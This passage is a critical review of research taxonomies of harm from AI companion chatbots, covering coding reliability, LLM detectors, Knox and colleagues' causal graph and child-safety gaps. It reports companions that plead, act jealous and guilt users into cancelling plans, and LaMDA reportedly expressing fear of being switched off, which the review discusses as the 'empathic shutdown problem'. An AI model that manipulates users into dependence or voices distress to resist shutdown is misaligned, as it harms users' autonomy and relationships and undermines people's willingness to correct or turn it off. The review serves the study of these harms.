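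| Level | Found in the transcripts | Never found |
|---|---|---|
| Individual (20) | Negative emotions (8), distress (6), sadness (5), anger (4), helplessness (2), loneliness (2), loss of autonomy (2), loss of self-trust (2), loss of confidence (1), damaged self-concept (1), mental adversity (1), lower well-being (1), boundary violation (1) | Depression, resignation, feeling unworthy of attention, poorer emotional adjustment, impaired memory, physical adversity, privacy violation |
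| Relationship (10) | Dependency (6), attachment (5), stress from conflict (2), lower satisfaction (1), lower quality (1), loss of trust (1), disassociation (1), displacement (1) | Lower commitment, feeling less authentic |
| Social (5) | Divorce (1) | Isolation, social exclusion, damage to social networks, social adversity |

Coders could count a bad state as relational harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI. A user's grief over a parent's death, for example, would count only if the companion made it worse. "Displacement" in this list means redirecting a feeling from one target to another, as in psychoanalysis, not time taken away from other people.

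### What the transcripts contained

The conversations came from an earlier study, *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI. Of these, 167 agreed to donate their chats. Nguyen and colleagues removed people who had sent only screenshots, which left 155 transcripts. They then dropped 41 that consisted entirely of role-play, because what users say in character may not reflect how they feel. That left 114 transcripts from 110 adults.

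Between three and five members of the team coded each transcript message by message, and a label stood only if a majority agreed. They measured their agreement before discussion with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0. The median was 0.76 across the 36 labels for which a score could be calculated, and 34 labels scored at least 0.60. This is decent agreement for judgements about other people's feelings. The lowest score was 0.53, for compulsive return.

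The reported raw agreement is harder to interpret. It is 56% for compulsive return, although only one of 12,726 user messages ended up with that label. If the figure covered all the messages, the coders would have disagreed about thousands of them. It probably covers a much smaller set, such as messages that at least one person had marked, but the paper doesn't specify. If alpha was calculated on the same small set, it is weak evidence of how consistently the coders would pick out rare behaviours from a whole conversation.

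At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of user messages. Those 72 transcripts typically had four such messages each, but the five with the most contained 60.7% of the total. Relational harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

### Does the list measure overreliance?

The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts ordinary uses of a companion. Nguyen and colleagues' example of sharing private life is a user who says that their parents have been fighting and that it has been hard, which is an ordinary thing to tell a confidant. Feeling less alone also counts, although many people would call it the main benefit of having a companion. The definition of emotional dependence includes simply acknowledging relief, which is close to the paper's own definition of harmless reliance.

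Only four of the 14 behaviours clearly match the paper's description of overreliance: compulsive return (compulsive), exclusivity and no need for others (exclusive), and emotional deference (reduces autonomy). Together they appeared in 13 to 24 transcripts, depending on how much they overlapped. By this stricter count, which is not the paper's own, 11% to 21% of transcripts would show overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues call the 14 behaviours "relevant to" overreliance and say that none of them proves it, but a reader who sees only the headline number could easily miss that.

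The transcripts were also short. Only 63 people's files had usable dates, and their median history covered 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours, in two sessions. A few very long histories pulled the average up to 92 days. Researchers can't observe a failed attempt to quit in a few hours, so finding only one case of compulsive return doesn't show that compulsion is rare. Length also affects the 63.2%, because a user who sends a thousand messages has far more chances to trigger one of 14 labels than a user who sends twenty.

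The same problem may explain why 13 of the 35 harms never appeared, including depression and four of the five social harms, such as isolation. These are among the most serious harms that critics of companions worry about, but they develop over months and mostly away from the screen. Their absence is not evidence that the users were unharmed, because chat histories of this length are a poor place to look for them.

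People who donate their chats may also differ from those who refuse. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), a Stanford study of 1,131 Character.AI users, included 237 donated chat histories. To account for this possible difference, it used a Heckman selection model, which estimates what makes people likely to donate and adjusts the results accordingly. Nguyen and colleagues make no such adjustment, but they report that their donors resemble the wider survey group in age and gender.

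Hwang and colleagues had also surveyed the same people about attachment, tolerance (needing more of the companion to get the same effect) and withdrawal (feeling bad without it). If the 14 behaviours indicate overreliance, people who reported strong withdrawal should show more of them in their chats. The taxonomy paper doesn't report that comparison. It would be more informative than coder agreement, because five coders can agree on who shares private details even if sharing them isn't a sign of overreliance.

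### Counting the same thing twice

Nguyen and colleagues listed behaviours and harms separately so that they could study how the two relate. This requires the lists to describe different things, but in places they overlap. Emotional dependence, on the behaviour list, means relying on the AI for comfort or support. Dependency, on the harm list, means relying on it for support, care or decisions, and becomes a problem when it is excessive. One of the paper's examples of dependency is a woman who thanks her chatbot because talking to it made her feel much better. Her thanks fit the definition of emotional dependence but show no clear harm.

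The paper counts 119 cases in which one of the five most common behaviours coincided with a harm. Dependency was the harm in 40 of them, more than the 19 times coders recorded it, because a message with several behaviours counts more than once. So a third of the apparent link between overreliance and harm comes from the dependency label, which nearly repeats the behaviour.

The paper also treats distress as both a behaviour and a harm. One user told her companion that it no longer seemed to care whether she came back. The paper uses this remark first as an example of attachment distress, the behaviour, and later as an example of distress, the harm. Four of the 14 behaviours involve being upset or emotionally affected by the AI, so they will coincide with negative emotions more or less by definition. A recount without the duplicated labels would show how much of the link remains.

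Some of the recorded harms also seem to have causes other than the chatbot. A woman who had cheated on her partner asked a dating-coach chatbot why she always felt like crying when she talked about it, and the coders recorded sadness. Another user realised how lonely they felt only after confiding in their companion, which might be a painful but useful discovery. Another of the 12 cases centres on a fictional breakup, despite the effort to remove role-play. Other examples are more convincing, such as that of a woman who described problems with her boyfriend to a chatbot, which kept attributing them to her own emotional patterns until she said she felt blamed. The true share of harmed users could be below 10.5% if the coders counted too much as harm, or above it if users were hurt in ways they never mentioned in their chats.

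### Can a language model spot the signs?

A company can't pay five people to read every conversation, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours. To keep the chats private, they used three models they could run on their own machines (Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7). They gave each model one user message at a time, with up to five messages on either side, and had it label a single behaviour as present or absent.

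The team scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) and recall (the share of real cases that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They set the pass mark at 0.70, along with a mark of 0.80 for the average of the F1 scores on the "yes" and "no" answers. Twelve of the 14 behaviours passed with at least one setup. Emotional deference, which appeared in 13 transcripts, scored 0.93. This is encouraging because handing over personal decisions is among the more worrying behaviours on the list.

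These scores are probably optimistic. The team tried 24 setups for each behaviour and reported the best one, without checking it on fresh conversations. The perfect score for feeling less alone came from GLM, while Kimi missed every case. Recall for that behaviour was always 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests the test contained only two real examples. The researchers warn that results for behaviours seen in only a few people may not apply to others. They also tested on a mix with one real case for every four others. Most of these behaviours are much rarer in ordinary chats, so false alarms would be a bigger problem there.

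All 24 setups missed every case of "no need for others" and "compulsive return". Their best overall score on these behaviours, 0.444, is what a program would get by always answering no. These were the two rarest behaviours, with five examples and one example respectively, so the failure may be due more to the data than to the models. The gap is still serious because these behaviours are the plainest signs of exclusive and compulsive use. A longer record of when someone opens the app would probably reveal compulsive return better than anything they type, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting usage patterns and users' own reports for this reason.

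### Recurring patterns and single signals

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a single signal should not trigger an intervention. Treating the AI as a genuine companion was the most widespread of the 12 behaviours and the hardest to detect. They think it means little by itself but is more worrying when it keeps recurring alongside dependence, deference, exclusivity or distress. They therefore advise against adding the behaviours up into one overreliance score. A companion might respond to repeated deference by asking what the user thinks before it gives an opinion, and to growing exclusivity by mentioning other people who could help. They want stronger evidence for more intrusive steps, because a false alarm could disrupt a relationship that is doing someone good.

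This advice is sensible and would avoid flagging most people who merely tell a chatbot about their day, but the study didn't test whether recurring patterns predict harm better than single signals do. The researchers closely read only the 12 transcripts with harm, and at least 60 others contained overreliance behaviours without any recorded harm. If dependence and deference recur just as often in those 60, the pattern is not a warning sign. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show that the behaviours cause or reliably predict harm, and they call for studies that follow users over time.

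## Which lasting traits of a companion might cause harm?

A designer who learns that Maya's companion pleads when she says goodbye, or that Maya no longer confides in anyone else, still has to work out what to change in the product. Knox and colleagues built a framework for this. It starts from a companion's traits and traces them back to the conditions that could cause them and forward to the harms they could do. Their causal graph has eight upstream causes, eighteen traits and eleven harms. They analyse four of the traits in detail and sketch the other fourteen.

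Knox gave his reasons in an interview for Sony AI's *Studying the Risks and Benefits of AI Companions*, published in April 2026. His co-author Peter Stone is Sony AI's chief scientist. Knox argued that harm is a matter of cause and effect, so an explanation has to identify something about the product. Designers can change a trait and see whether users do better. He also thought that people were borrowing categories such as privacy and addiction from social media and missing what is particular to a relationship.

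### The causes and the harms

The last column of each table lists the detailed traits that Knox and colleagues connect to the cause or harm. "Anxiety" means high attachment anxiety, "no endpoint" means the relationship has no natural end, "closure" means vulnerability to the product shutting down, and "protectiveness" means a tendency to make users protective.

| Upstream cause | What it means | Traits it might produce |
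|---|---|---|
| Digital nature | The companion is software, so it never ages or sleeps, but it needs servers and support | Anxiety, no endpoint, closure |
| Training data | The model learned from text that displays the trait | Anxiety |
| Misaligned objectives | Developers optimise for something other than the user's good, such as time spent chatting | Anxiety, protectiveness |
| Commercial incentives | The company earns more by holding on to users, or by dropping a product that loses money | All four |
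| Short design cycles | The company releases the product before it can see how long relationships turn out | Anxiety, no endpoint, closure |
| Lack of norms | Nobody has agreed how companions should behave or how companies should retire them | All four |
| Designing for believability | Designers want users to suspend disbelief about the companion's feelings and desires | Anxiety, protectiveness |
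| Designing for first-order agency | The product serves what users want now, like handing a cigarette to someone who wants to quit | Anxiety, no endpoint |

| Harm | What it means | Traits that might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced emotional well-being | More suffering or less happiness | All four |
| Reduced autonomy | Less capacity to set and pursue one's own ends | Anxiety, no endpoint, protectiveness |
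| Reduced connection with the physical world | Less involvement with offline places, practices and things | No endpoint |
| Diminished quality of human relationships | Bonds with people lose depth, mutuality or meaning | Anxiety, no endpoint, protectiveness |
| Deception | Someone's wilful misrepresentation leads a person to believe something false | Closure, protectiveness |
| Reduced social belonging | Less dependable membership in groups the person values | Anxiety, protectiveness |
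| Human death | A person dies | Anxiety, closure, protectiveness |
| Injustice | People lose equal rights, equal treatment under the rules or a fair chance | Protectiveness |
| Unequal distribution of well-being | Some people fare much better than others, which some philosophers consider bad in itself | None |
| Reduced resources | Less time, money, attention or effort to spend on other things | No endpoint, closure |
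| Reduced human social influence | AI systems shape people more, and other people shape them less | Anxiety, no endpoint |

The first nine harms are meant to be bad in themselves, and the last two matter because of their consequences. The passages on anxiety and protectiveness use the term "social exclusion", which is listed in the table as reduced social belonging.

### How a trait got onto the list

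Knox and colleagues collected candidate traits from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction. Their team, which includes computer scientists, a psychologist, a lawyer and literary scholars, kept the traits it found plausibly harmful. For each trait covered in detail, the team provided a short story or quotation, an icon, examples, causes, harms, and a comparison with a realistic alternative.

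The paper draws on science fiction, an unusual source for work on product safety, because novelists and screenwriters can spot a risk long before researchers discuss it or anyone observes it. Its best example is Ted Chiang's 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, written before Replika existed. In the novella, the platform that hosts a group of digital creatures is closing, and their owners can't afford to move them to another. A company offers to pay in return for the right to make sexual versions of the creatures. According to Sony AI, Knox recalled that the team often lacked concrete examples at first, and that real ones appeared during the year they spent writing.

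Fiction is a good source of hypotheses, but it doesn't show how likely they are, and it tends to feature dramatic dangers. For example, the list includes criminals copying someone's companion and torturing the copy for ransom, which is another idea from Chiang.

### High attachment anxiety

Psychologists commonly measure adult attachment on two scales, anxiety and avoidance. People who score high on anxiety fear rejection and seek closeness intensely (*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, 2026). Knox and colleagues apply the term "attachment anxiety" to companions that act this way. Such a companion is needy, manipulates the user when they spend time with others, and turns hostile when the user seems unavailable. The trait belongs to the companion, not the user, but a University of Texas news item, *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson, 2026),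 describes it partly as anxiety that the user develops.

The paper's main example is a 2023 conversation between the reporter Kevin Roose and an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Roose said he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner. The chatbot replied that the dinner was boring, that he and his spouse didn't love each other, and that he was in love with the chatbot. This conversation shows a behaviour, but a single conversation can't establish a lasting trait.

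In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, one woman described saying good morning to her companion and telling him she loved him. He kept asking whether she meant it, so she had to keep swearing that she did. Another user's companion objected when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she began calling him "my boy best friend", which the companion accepted a little better. When she travelled to her boyfriend's city, it sent notifications asking where she was and why she wasn't with it.

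All eight upstream causes have an arrow to this trait:

- Developers who optimise for engagement may end up with a system that behaves like an insecure partner, because guilt keeps people talking.
- Companies have a commercial reason to leave that behaviour in place.
- Short design cycles leave little time to test how attachment develops.
- Software can message a user at any hour, which allows more possessiveness than a human partner could manage.
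- Without agreed norms, developers face little pressure to add safeguards.
- Training data contains plenty of jealous lovers, from online forums as well as fiction.
- Designers who want a believable character may give it insecurities.
- Some users ask for the trait. Character.AI has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend", and a designer who gives users whatever they choose will supply it.

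Training data is probably the better explanation for Bing, since Microsoft had little to gain from a search assistant that declared its love. Engagement is a more plausible explanation when a companion app sends jealous notifications.

One proposed harm is that users would see less of other people to avoid upsetting the companion, which would reduce their autonomy and sense of belonging and damage their friendships. If this happened across a whole population, people would have less influence on one another. Constantly reassuring the companion could also exhaust users and lower their well-being. Younger users might learn that jealousy is normal in a relationship. Another proposed harm is death, and the cited example is a Florida teenager who killed himself after growing close to a possessive Character.AI chatbot.

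*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) suggests why pleading might work. People have one motivational system for seeking comfort when they are distressed and another for giving comfort when someone else is. A companion that acts hurt engages both, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need them. On this account, caring for the AI leaves the user with less care to give friends.

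Some evidence suggests that the first step is too simple. The woman who renamed her boyfriend hid part of her life from a chatbot, which is a kind of loss, but she still went to see him. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of accounts relevant to teenagers, reports that some users felt guilty about leaving a chatbot or pursuing offline relationships because it had been so responsive. In one account, a user praised the chatbot for never asking for anything in return. If attentiveness alone can make users feel guilty about offline relationships, removing the jealousy would not remove all of the harm.

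The better companion in the comparison responds happily when users have other plans and warmly when they mention other people. Knox and colleagues add that a therapist who fostered dependency or discouraged outside relationships would be committing malpractice, at least by ethical standards. This comparison of designs is the most convincing of their four because a developer could change how the companion handles goodbyes while changing almost nothing else.

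### Relationships that never end, and products that do

Human relationships end when people die, move away, quarrel or change. An AI companion can go on indefinitely, so the user has to end the relationship. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realised that one day they would no longer be able to talk to their companion, and wanted to know how to make sure it could "go on without me". The question bothered the user so much that they hadn't spoken to the companion for about a day.

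The authors suggest that such obligations reduce users' autonomy, take time and money, and draw people away from friends and the offline world. They concede that human relationships can end terribly too, and that endless companionship may be no worse. Their argument therefore depends on comparison with a better companion, one designed to grow more independent over time, want longer breaks, or reach the end of its story. One model they use is Tamagotchi, the virtual pets of the 1990s. Neglected pets died, which upset children, but some later versions grew up, found a partner and left.

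A companion that leaves of its own accord might not bring much relief. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed posts about lost companions from five Reddit forums and found that users who had ended the relationship themselves had more closure. If Maya's companion announced that its journey was complete, she might feel it as another loss she didn't choose. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose telling users about the ending from the first day. One of their prototypes is a cloud-shaped companion with few human features and a fixed life cycle. It helps the user practise social skills before it leaves. They offer it as a starting point for discussion, not a tested product.

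Vulnerability to closure is the opposite problem. A company goes bankrupt, drops a product or updates it so heavily that users no longer recognise their companion. The proposed harms are grief, money and effort spent trying to save the companion, deception, and possibly death if someone relied on the companion for mental health support. Deception, defined as wilful misrepresentation, fits poorly here because a company that runs out of money hasn't necessarily misled anyone. It would fit better if the company had advertised a companion for life while knowing that it might close.

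They propose that companies publish a closure plan at launch. The plan could include insurance that pays for the servers, a commitment to release the code, or a format that lets users take their companion elsewhere. This would be useful even if the predicted harms were rare, because customers would know before signing up what would happen if the service closed.

### Protectiveness and the empathic shutdown problem

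A companion that expresses fear, need or suffering may make users want to protect it. Knox and colleagues discuss Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became worried about the company's chatbot LaMDA after it reportedly expressed a fear of being turned off. He looked for a lawyer to represent it and made confidential information public, and Google fired him. Knox and colleagues claim that companionship creates pressure to protect AI systems whether or not the systems warrant it, and they set aside the question of whether LaMDA did.

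The proposed causes of the trait are believable design, engagement targets, commercial incentives and missing norms. The harms range from private guilt to political conflict over AI rights. Users might also give AI compassion and activism that could otherwise have gone to people or animals, or press companies to remove safety restrictions that seem cruel to the AI.

AI safety researchers have long asked whether an advanced system would let people switch it off. Knox and colleagues raise a related question, which is whether people who care about a companion would be willing to switch it off, even if they believed it was dangerous. They call this the empathic shutdown problem, and compare such reluctance to that of families who shield a relative who has committed a crime. Even a moderately addictive companion could do a lot of harm in total if millions of users defended it.

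The best evidence the paper cites is a 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues with Nao, a small humanoid robot. For some participants, chosen at random, the robot objected fearfully to being turned off. These participants left it on more often than the others did, and many gave compassion as a reason. This supports the claim that a machine's expressions of fear lead people to protect it. The experiment didn't test whether people would protect a machine they had reason to think dangerous, because leaving Nao on was harmless and nobody had reason to think otherwise.

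Under the recommended design, a companion avoids expressing vulnerability by default and reassures users with lines such as "I don't experience distress when offline." The recommendation has two exceptions. One is for designers who believe their system has moral status. The other is for products such as AI pets, where caring for the companion is the purpose and the benefit clearly outweighs the harm.

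*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues against restricting emotional expression for everyone. It objects that isolated users would lose real support, that many would move to less regulated systems, and that a colder reply can hurt someone whose distress comes from not being believed. These are good objections to banning empathy in chatbots, but they hardly apply to the advice about protectiveness, because a companion can tell Maya that her day sounds awful without claiming to be lonely itself.

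### The other fourteen traits

| Group | Traits |
|---|---|
| Inhuman capabilities | Many relationships at once; computational speed; exact and permanent memory; high capacity for emotional dissonance |
| Inhuman vulnerabilities | User-editable state; copyability; susceptibility to obsolescence |
| Manner towards the user | Sycophancy; unconditional amiability |
| Effects on human relationships | Limited group interaction; ability to offer healthier relationships than people can; tolerance of subordination; tolerance of abuse |
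| Effects on society | Persuasiveness |

User-editable state means users can rewrite a companion's memories or personality, or return it to an earlier version. Suppose Maya quarrels with her companion and resets it to the day before. The reset erases the quarrel, so she gets no practice at apologising. Knox and colleagues also imagine users who keep resetting a companion to try to make it perfect. They admit that it's hard to predict whether any of this would do harm.

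An unconditionally amiable companion never gets angry at users or dislikes them. This trait is easy to confuse with sycophancy, but an amiable companion may still correct users and refuse dangerous requests, while a sycophantic one flatters them and agrees when they are wrong. A developer could therefore remove sycophancy and leave unconditional amiability in place. The suspected harm is that users who can be nasty without consequence have less reason to change, and may grow less patient with people who do react. Tolerance of abuse is the extreme case, and the authors suggest temporary timeouts after hostile exchanges.

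Emotional dissonance is the gap between what someone expresses and what they feel or intend. Maintaining this gap tires people, which limits how long they can do it. A chatbot doesn't tire, so it could seem warm indefinitely while working against the user.

Limited group interaction is a more mundane problem and probably easier to fix. A companion that can't tell several people apart works best with one person alone, so time with it is spent away from other people.

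The strangest trait on the list is the ability to offer healthier relationships than people can. If companions became better company than humans, people might come to see friends as a burden. But the paper acknowledges that this could improve some measures of well-being, and it defines harm as leaving someone worse off overall. The objection is mostly about the value of human relationships in themselves, so measuring how users feel would not settle it.

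### Turning an arrow into a hypothesis

A proposed causal link such as "high attachment anxiety → diminished quality of human relationships" is still too vague for a test to disprove. It needs to specify what to vary, what to measure, and what result would count against it.

To test whether a jealous companion harms its users' relationships, a researcher could prepare two versions with the same model, memory and general warmth. When the user says goodbye or mentions a friend, one version acts hurt and the other wishes them a good time. Volunteers would use a randomly assigned version for two months and record how many hours they spend with other people. A friend or partner of each volunteer would rate the relationship before and after. If the study were large enough to detect a modest drop and the two groups ended up with similar hours and ratings, that would count against the claim that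 jealousy in a companion causes these harms. Researchers who don't want to give anyone a jealous companion could start with a product that already has the trait and remove it for half of its users.

The same study could test De Freitas's prediction that guilt and a sense of responsibility for the AI help to explain why companion users see less of other people, even after allowing for how much comfort they seek from it. If users of the hurt version withdrew from their friends without feeling any more responsible for the companion, that would count against his explanation, though the companion's hurt might still cause the withdrawal. The study may also need more than two versions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, and users' attachment peaked at a moderate setting, which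 a comparison of the two extremes might have missed.

The second example is an arrow on the left of the graph, "misaligned objectives → high attachment anxiety". To test it, a developer would train two copies of a model, one with a reward for longer sessions and one with a reward for users' later judgement that the time was well spent. A simulated user would then send both copies the same few hundred goodbyes and mentions of friends. Coders would count the needy, jealous or guilt-inducing replies without knowing which copy wrote them. If both copies produce them equally often, the objective is probably not the source. Testing the model before this training would show whether it had already picked up the habit from its data. This arrow is much easier to test than the first because no person has to talk to either copy.

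### Weaknesses of the graph

The four detailed traits together have 44 of a possible 76 arrows, counted from the paper's text. The graph includes more than half of its possible arrows, so it doesn't rule out much. It also doesn't show how strong each relationship is, so the arrow from product closure to death looks just like the arrow from product closure to wasted money. Knox and colleagues say openly that theirs is a conceptual article, which proposes causal relationships without testing them, and they argue that the graph can guide designers and regulators before evidence is available. Using it that way is reasonable as long as nobody cites the proposed relationships as findings.

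Some of the causes also explain little. Every AI companion is digital, so digital nature can't explain why one is jealous and another isn't. The authors describe each cause as a possible point of intervention, but nobody can change a companion's digital nature. Commercial incentives and missing norms have arrows to all four detailed traits, which may well be right but doesn't help a developer decide which trait to look for first.

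The graph omits links within a column and links that run backwards. The paper deliberately gives these links little attention, though it mentions that commercial incentives could shorten design cycles and that a society with fewer resources might shorten them further. Leaving the links out keeps the graph readable, but the paper's argument depends on links between harms, for instance when it suggests that isolation and lost autonomy will in turn lower well-being. Feedback may matter even more, because a loop between loneliness and companion use could make a small first effect grow. The graph has no variables indexed by time to represent such a loop, and no moderators such as the user's living situation.

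The authors chose the eighteen traits using only their own judgement. They describe no systematic search and no check on whether another team would choose the same ones. They call the list of harms a working set from a "careful yet informal process". The traits leave out one plausible candidate. Chen and Hiniker found companions that insisted they truly existed, but the framework treats that sort of believability as a cause of other traits rather than a trait itself. The authors focused on harm deliberately. Knox told Sony AI that the paper could have said more about benefits, but that companies already have strong incentives to advertise them.

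### Advice to designers and regulators

Knox and colleagues end with recommendations they call preliminary. Besides those already mentioned, they want companions that several people can use together and that disagree gently when a user is wrong. They say companies should preserve shared history through upgrades, prevent unauthorised copying, and decide before release what moral status they think a companion has. For minors, they suggest disabling romance and sexual role-play, and making very heavy use less convenient. They ask regulators to consider risk warnings, mandatory reports of serious incidents, outside audits, and limits on some practices that maximise engagement.

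Most of this advice is a small burden compared with the harms it might prevent, but parts of it conflict. In one of the paper's model replies, the companion tells a user with plans that it feels calm knowing the user has other relationships, which conflicts with the advice to be open about being a computer system. The paper also suggests that a companion might desire a dignified termination once it has served its purpose. A user who loves the companion could find that wish heartbreaking and feel protective of it, which is the response the paper wants to avoid. A companion that stays intact through each upgrade also has no natural endpoint.

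Designers will have to choose between these, and the graph can't help them because its arrows don't show how strong each link is. The paper's suggestions about measurement may be more useful. It recommends that companies track signs such as social withdrawal, or users making large sacrifices to protect a companion, and that they publish controlled evaluations even when the results are negative.

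## Do the classifications agree, and what do they miss?

Two researchers could read the same conversation, apply two of these schemes correctly and report different harms, because the schemes sort different things.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Evidence | Whom the harms affect | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | What the companion says and does, and its role | 35,390 Replika excerpts that users posted | Mainly the user, sometimes other people or society | Who started the harmful exchange, but not why the product behaves that way |
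| Agarwal and colleagues | The part a companion plays in someone's life, and signs of addiction | 8,207 exchanges that users described on Reddit | The user | None, only associations |
| Chandra and colleagues | Chatbot behaviour, its impact, and the user's situation | 290 incidents from a survey | The user and people close to them | Whatever participants thought had caused the impact |
| Nguyen and colleagues | How the user relies on the companion and, separately, any harm | 114 donated transcripts | The user, particular relationships, and the user's social life | None, though each harm needs a visible link to the AI |
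| Knox and colleagues | Lasting traits of the product | Incidents, expert discussion, fiction and the team's judgement | The user, the user's relationships, and society | Hypotheses about what produces each trait and what it leads to |

The levels of harm match less well than their names suggest. Nguyen and colleagues' highest level, "social", covers the user's own circle, such as losing contact with a group of friends. Knox and colleagues' highest level is society as a whole. Zhang and colleagues touch on society mostly through misinformation. So only Knox and colleagues deal at length with harm to a whole population, and their scheme has the least data behind it.

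### One goodbye, five sets of labels

Suppose Maya tells her AI companion that she is leaving for dinner with friends. It replies that it will be lonely without her. She writes that she has cancelled and will stay. The labels below follow from each scheme's definitions, although another coder might choose some labels differently.

| Scheme | The companion's reply | Maya's cancelled dinner |
|---|---|---|
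| Zhang and colleagues | Manipulation, with the companion as perpetrator | No label |
| Agarwal and colleagues | No label | Conflict with the rest of life |
| Chandra and colleagues | Human-like reply | Choosing AI over people, or social withdrawal |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No label | Behaviour: genuine companion. Harm: social exclusion |
| Knox and colleagues | High attachment anxiety or a tendency to make users protective, if it recurs | Less autonomy and weaker friendships, as hypotheses |

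Zhang and colleagues and Knox and colleagues agree that something is wrong with the reply. But a coder using Zhang's scheme could also call it misinformation, because that category includes a chatbot's false claims about itself. Chandra and colleagues have no label for guilt. Their "persuasion" label requires a user to doubt their own perceptions, memory or reality, which Maya does not. The only label left is "human-like reply", which would apply equally to a friendly joke.

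The closest match for the cancelled dinner is social exclusion, one of the harms on Nguyen and colleagues' list. In its implicit form, circumstances linked to the relationship keep someone from joining others in an activity. Social exclusion is also one of the 13 harms that their coders never found. Of the 14 behaviours they list, Maya's message fits only "genuine companion", which they think means little by itself. They built detectors for the behaviours but not for the harms, so a company running those detectors on this conversation would get one weak signal.

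Small changes to the story show what each scheme leaves out. If Maya had gone to dinner anyway, Zhang's label for the reply would still apply, but Nguyen's harm label would not. If the companion had wished her a good evening and she had stayed because she preferred its company, no label from Zhang and colleagues would apply, and neither would Knox and colleagues' attachment anxiety. Chandra's "choosing AI over people" would still fit, and Nguyen's "no need for others" might too.

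No scheme has a rule for repetition. Zhang's coders judged one excerpt at a time, Chandra's judged one incident, and Nguyen's judged one message with its context. Knox and colleagues describe standing tendencies but don't say how many pleas over how many weeks would establish one, so a tester would have to choose that threshold.

The best scheme therefore depends on the question. Zhang's is the most useful for deciding which replies to test for, and *CompanionSafe* and two other recent safety studies have adopted its 13 types. Nguyen's suits a company that wants to know whether a particular customer's reliance is becoming a problem. Chandra's can help explain why a reply hurt one person and not another, and Agarwal's suggests which kinds of relationship to study first. Knox's is the place to start for a designer who knows about the pleading and wants to find its source.

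### What general lists of AI harm cover

General classifications cover many harms that the companion schemes leave out. Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language model risks has six areas, from hate speech to environmental and socioeconomic harm. Shelby and colleagues (2023) sort the harms of algorithms into five broad categories, including demeaning portrayals of a group and unfair access to things such as jobs or loans. Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) classify harms from AI and automation in general.

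Maya's trouble could fit under a broad heading such as psychological or interpersonal harm, but a tester couldn't tell from that heading what to look for in the months before she became lonely. Chandra and colleagues argue that general taxonomies give psychological risk too little attention by treating it as a sub-category, and that they concentrate on well-documented risks. Zhang and colleagues based their first list on such taxonomies and rewrote it because of a similar gap.

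Gabriel and colleagues' 2024 work on the ethics of AI assistants comes much closer. Knox and colleagues point to its detailed chapters on influence, anthropomorphism, appropriate relationships and trust, which also discuss how harms and benefits come about. So general work on AI ethics does address relationships, but a coder would still have to turn those chapters into definitions precise enough to label a conversation.

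The categories are narrower in the tools companies and researchers use for testing. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories from 17 safety filters, benchmarks and policies. They could reliably classify 144 by what each describes. Of these, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and only 15 the user's state or the effect on the user. Fourteen of those 15 come from benchmarks for children or young people, and the other is OpenAI's self-harm category.

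Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, has 14 categories of harmful output, including violent crime, hate and false information about elections, but none that fits an AI companion saying "I'll be lonely without you."

### What schemes for children add

Recent schemes for children pay more attention to relationships. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of parenting and teenage forums on Reddit, uses a classification by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker (2026). It divides the risks of children's companion use into five groups:

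- data harvesting and privacy
- overtrust
- sexual interactions
- attachment and manipulation
- dependence and compulsive use

If Maya were 13, the label "attachment and manipulation" would cover her whole exchange. The label is convenient for a parent, but it combines what a child feels with what a product does, so a researcher who used it could not test whether manipulation leads to attachment.

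Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, started from five guides by psychologists and child-safety groups, then searched two databases of AI incidents for risks the guides had missed. One of the six resulting categories covers a child's relationships with people or with AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on 1,331 incidents involving children, argues that harms to children need finer categories than harms to adults. "Sexual content", for example, is too broad to distinguish grooming from coercive role-play, and how serious either is depends on the child's stage of development. The paper also separates harm to users from harm to children who never used the system, such as those shown in fake images.

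The 17 systems also have no category for a child who reports that another person is hurting them, a gap that Egal and Taskin found. They imagine a girl who asks a chatbot for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. The chatbot helps with the homework.

The companion schemes do only slightly better. Zhang's "disregard" would fit a reply that ignored the girl's arm. Nguyen and colleagues designed their scheme for adults, and its only label for her remark would be "sharing private life", a possible sign of relying too much on AI. The abuse would not count as relational harm, because it began offline and had nothing to do with the chatbot. The scheme would therefore miss the urgent fact that a child has told someone she is being hurt.

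Egal and Taskin wrote five such disclosures and sent them to six consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, in August 2026. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots did recognise abuse when the child said it was happening to a friend and asked how to keep it secret. Thirty replies are too few to show how often chatbots miss a disclosure, but they are enough to justify a category for missed disclosures.

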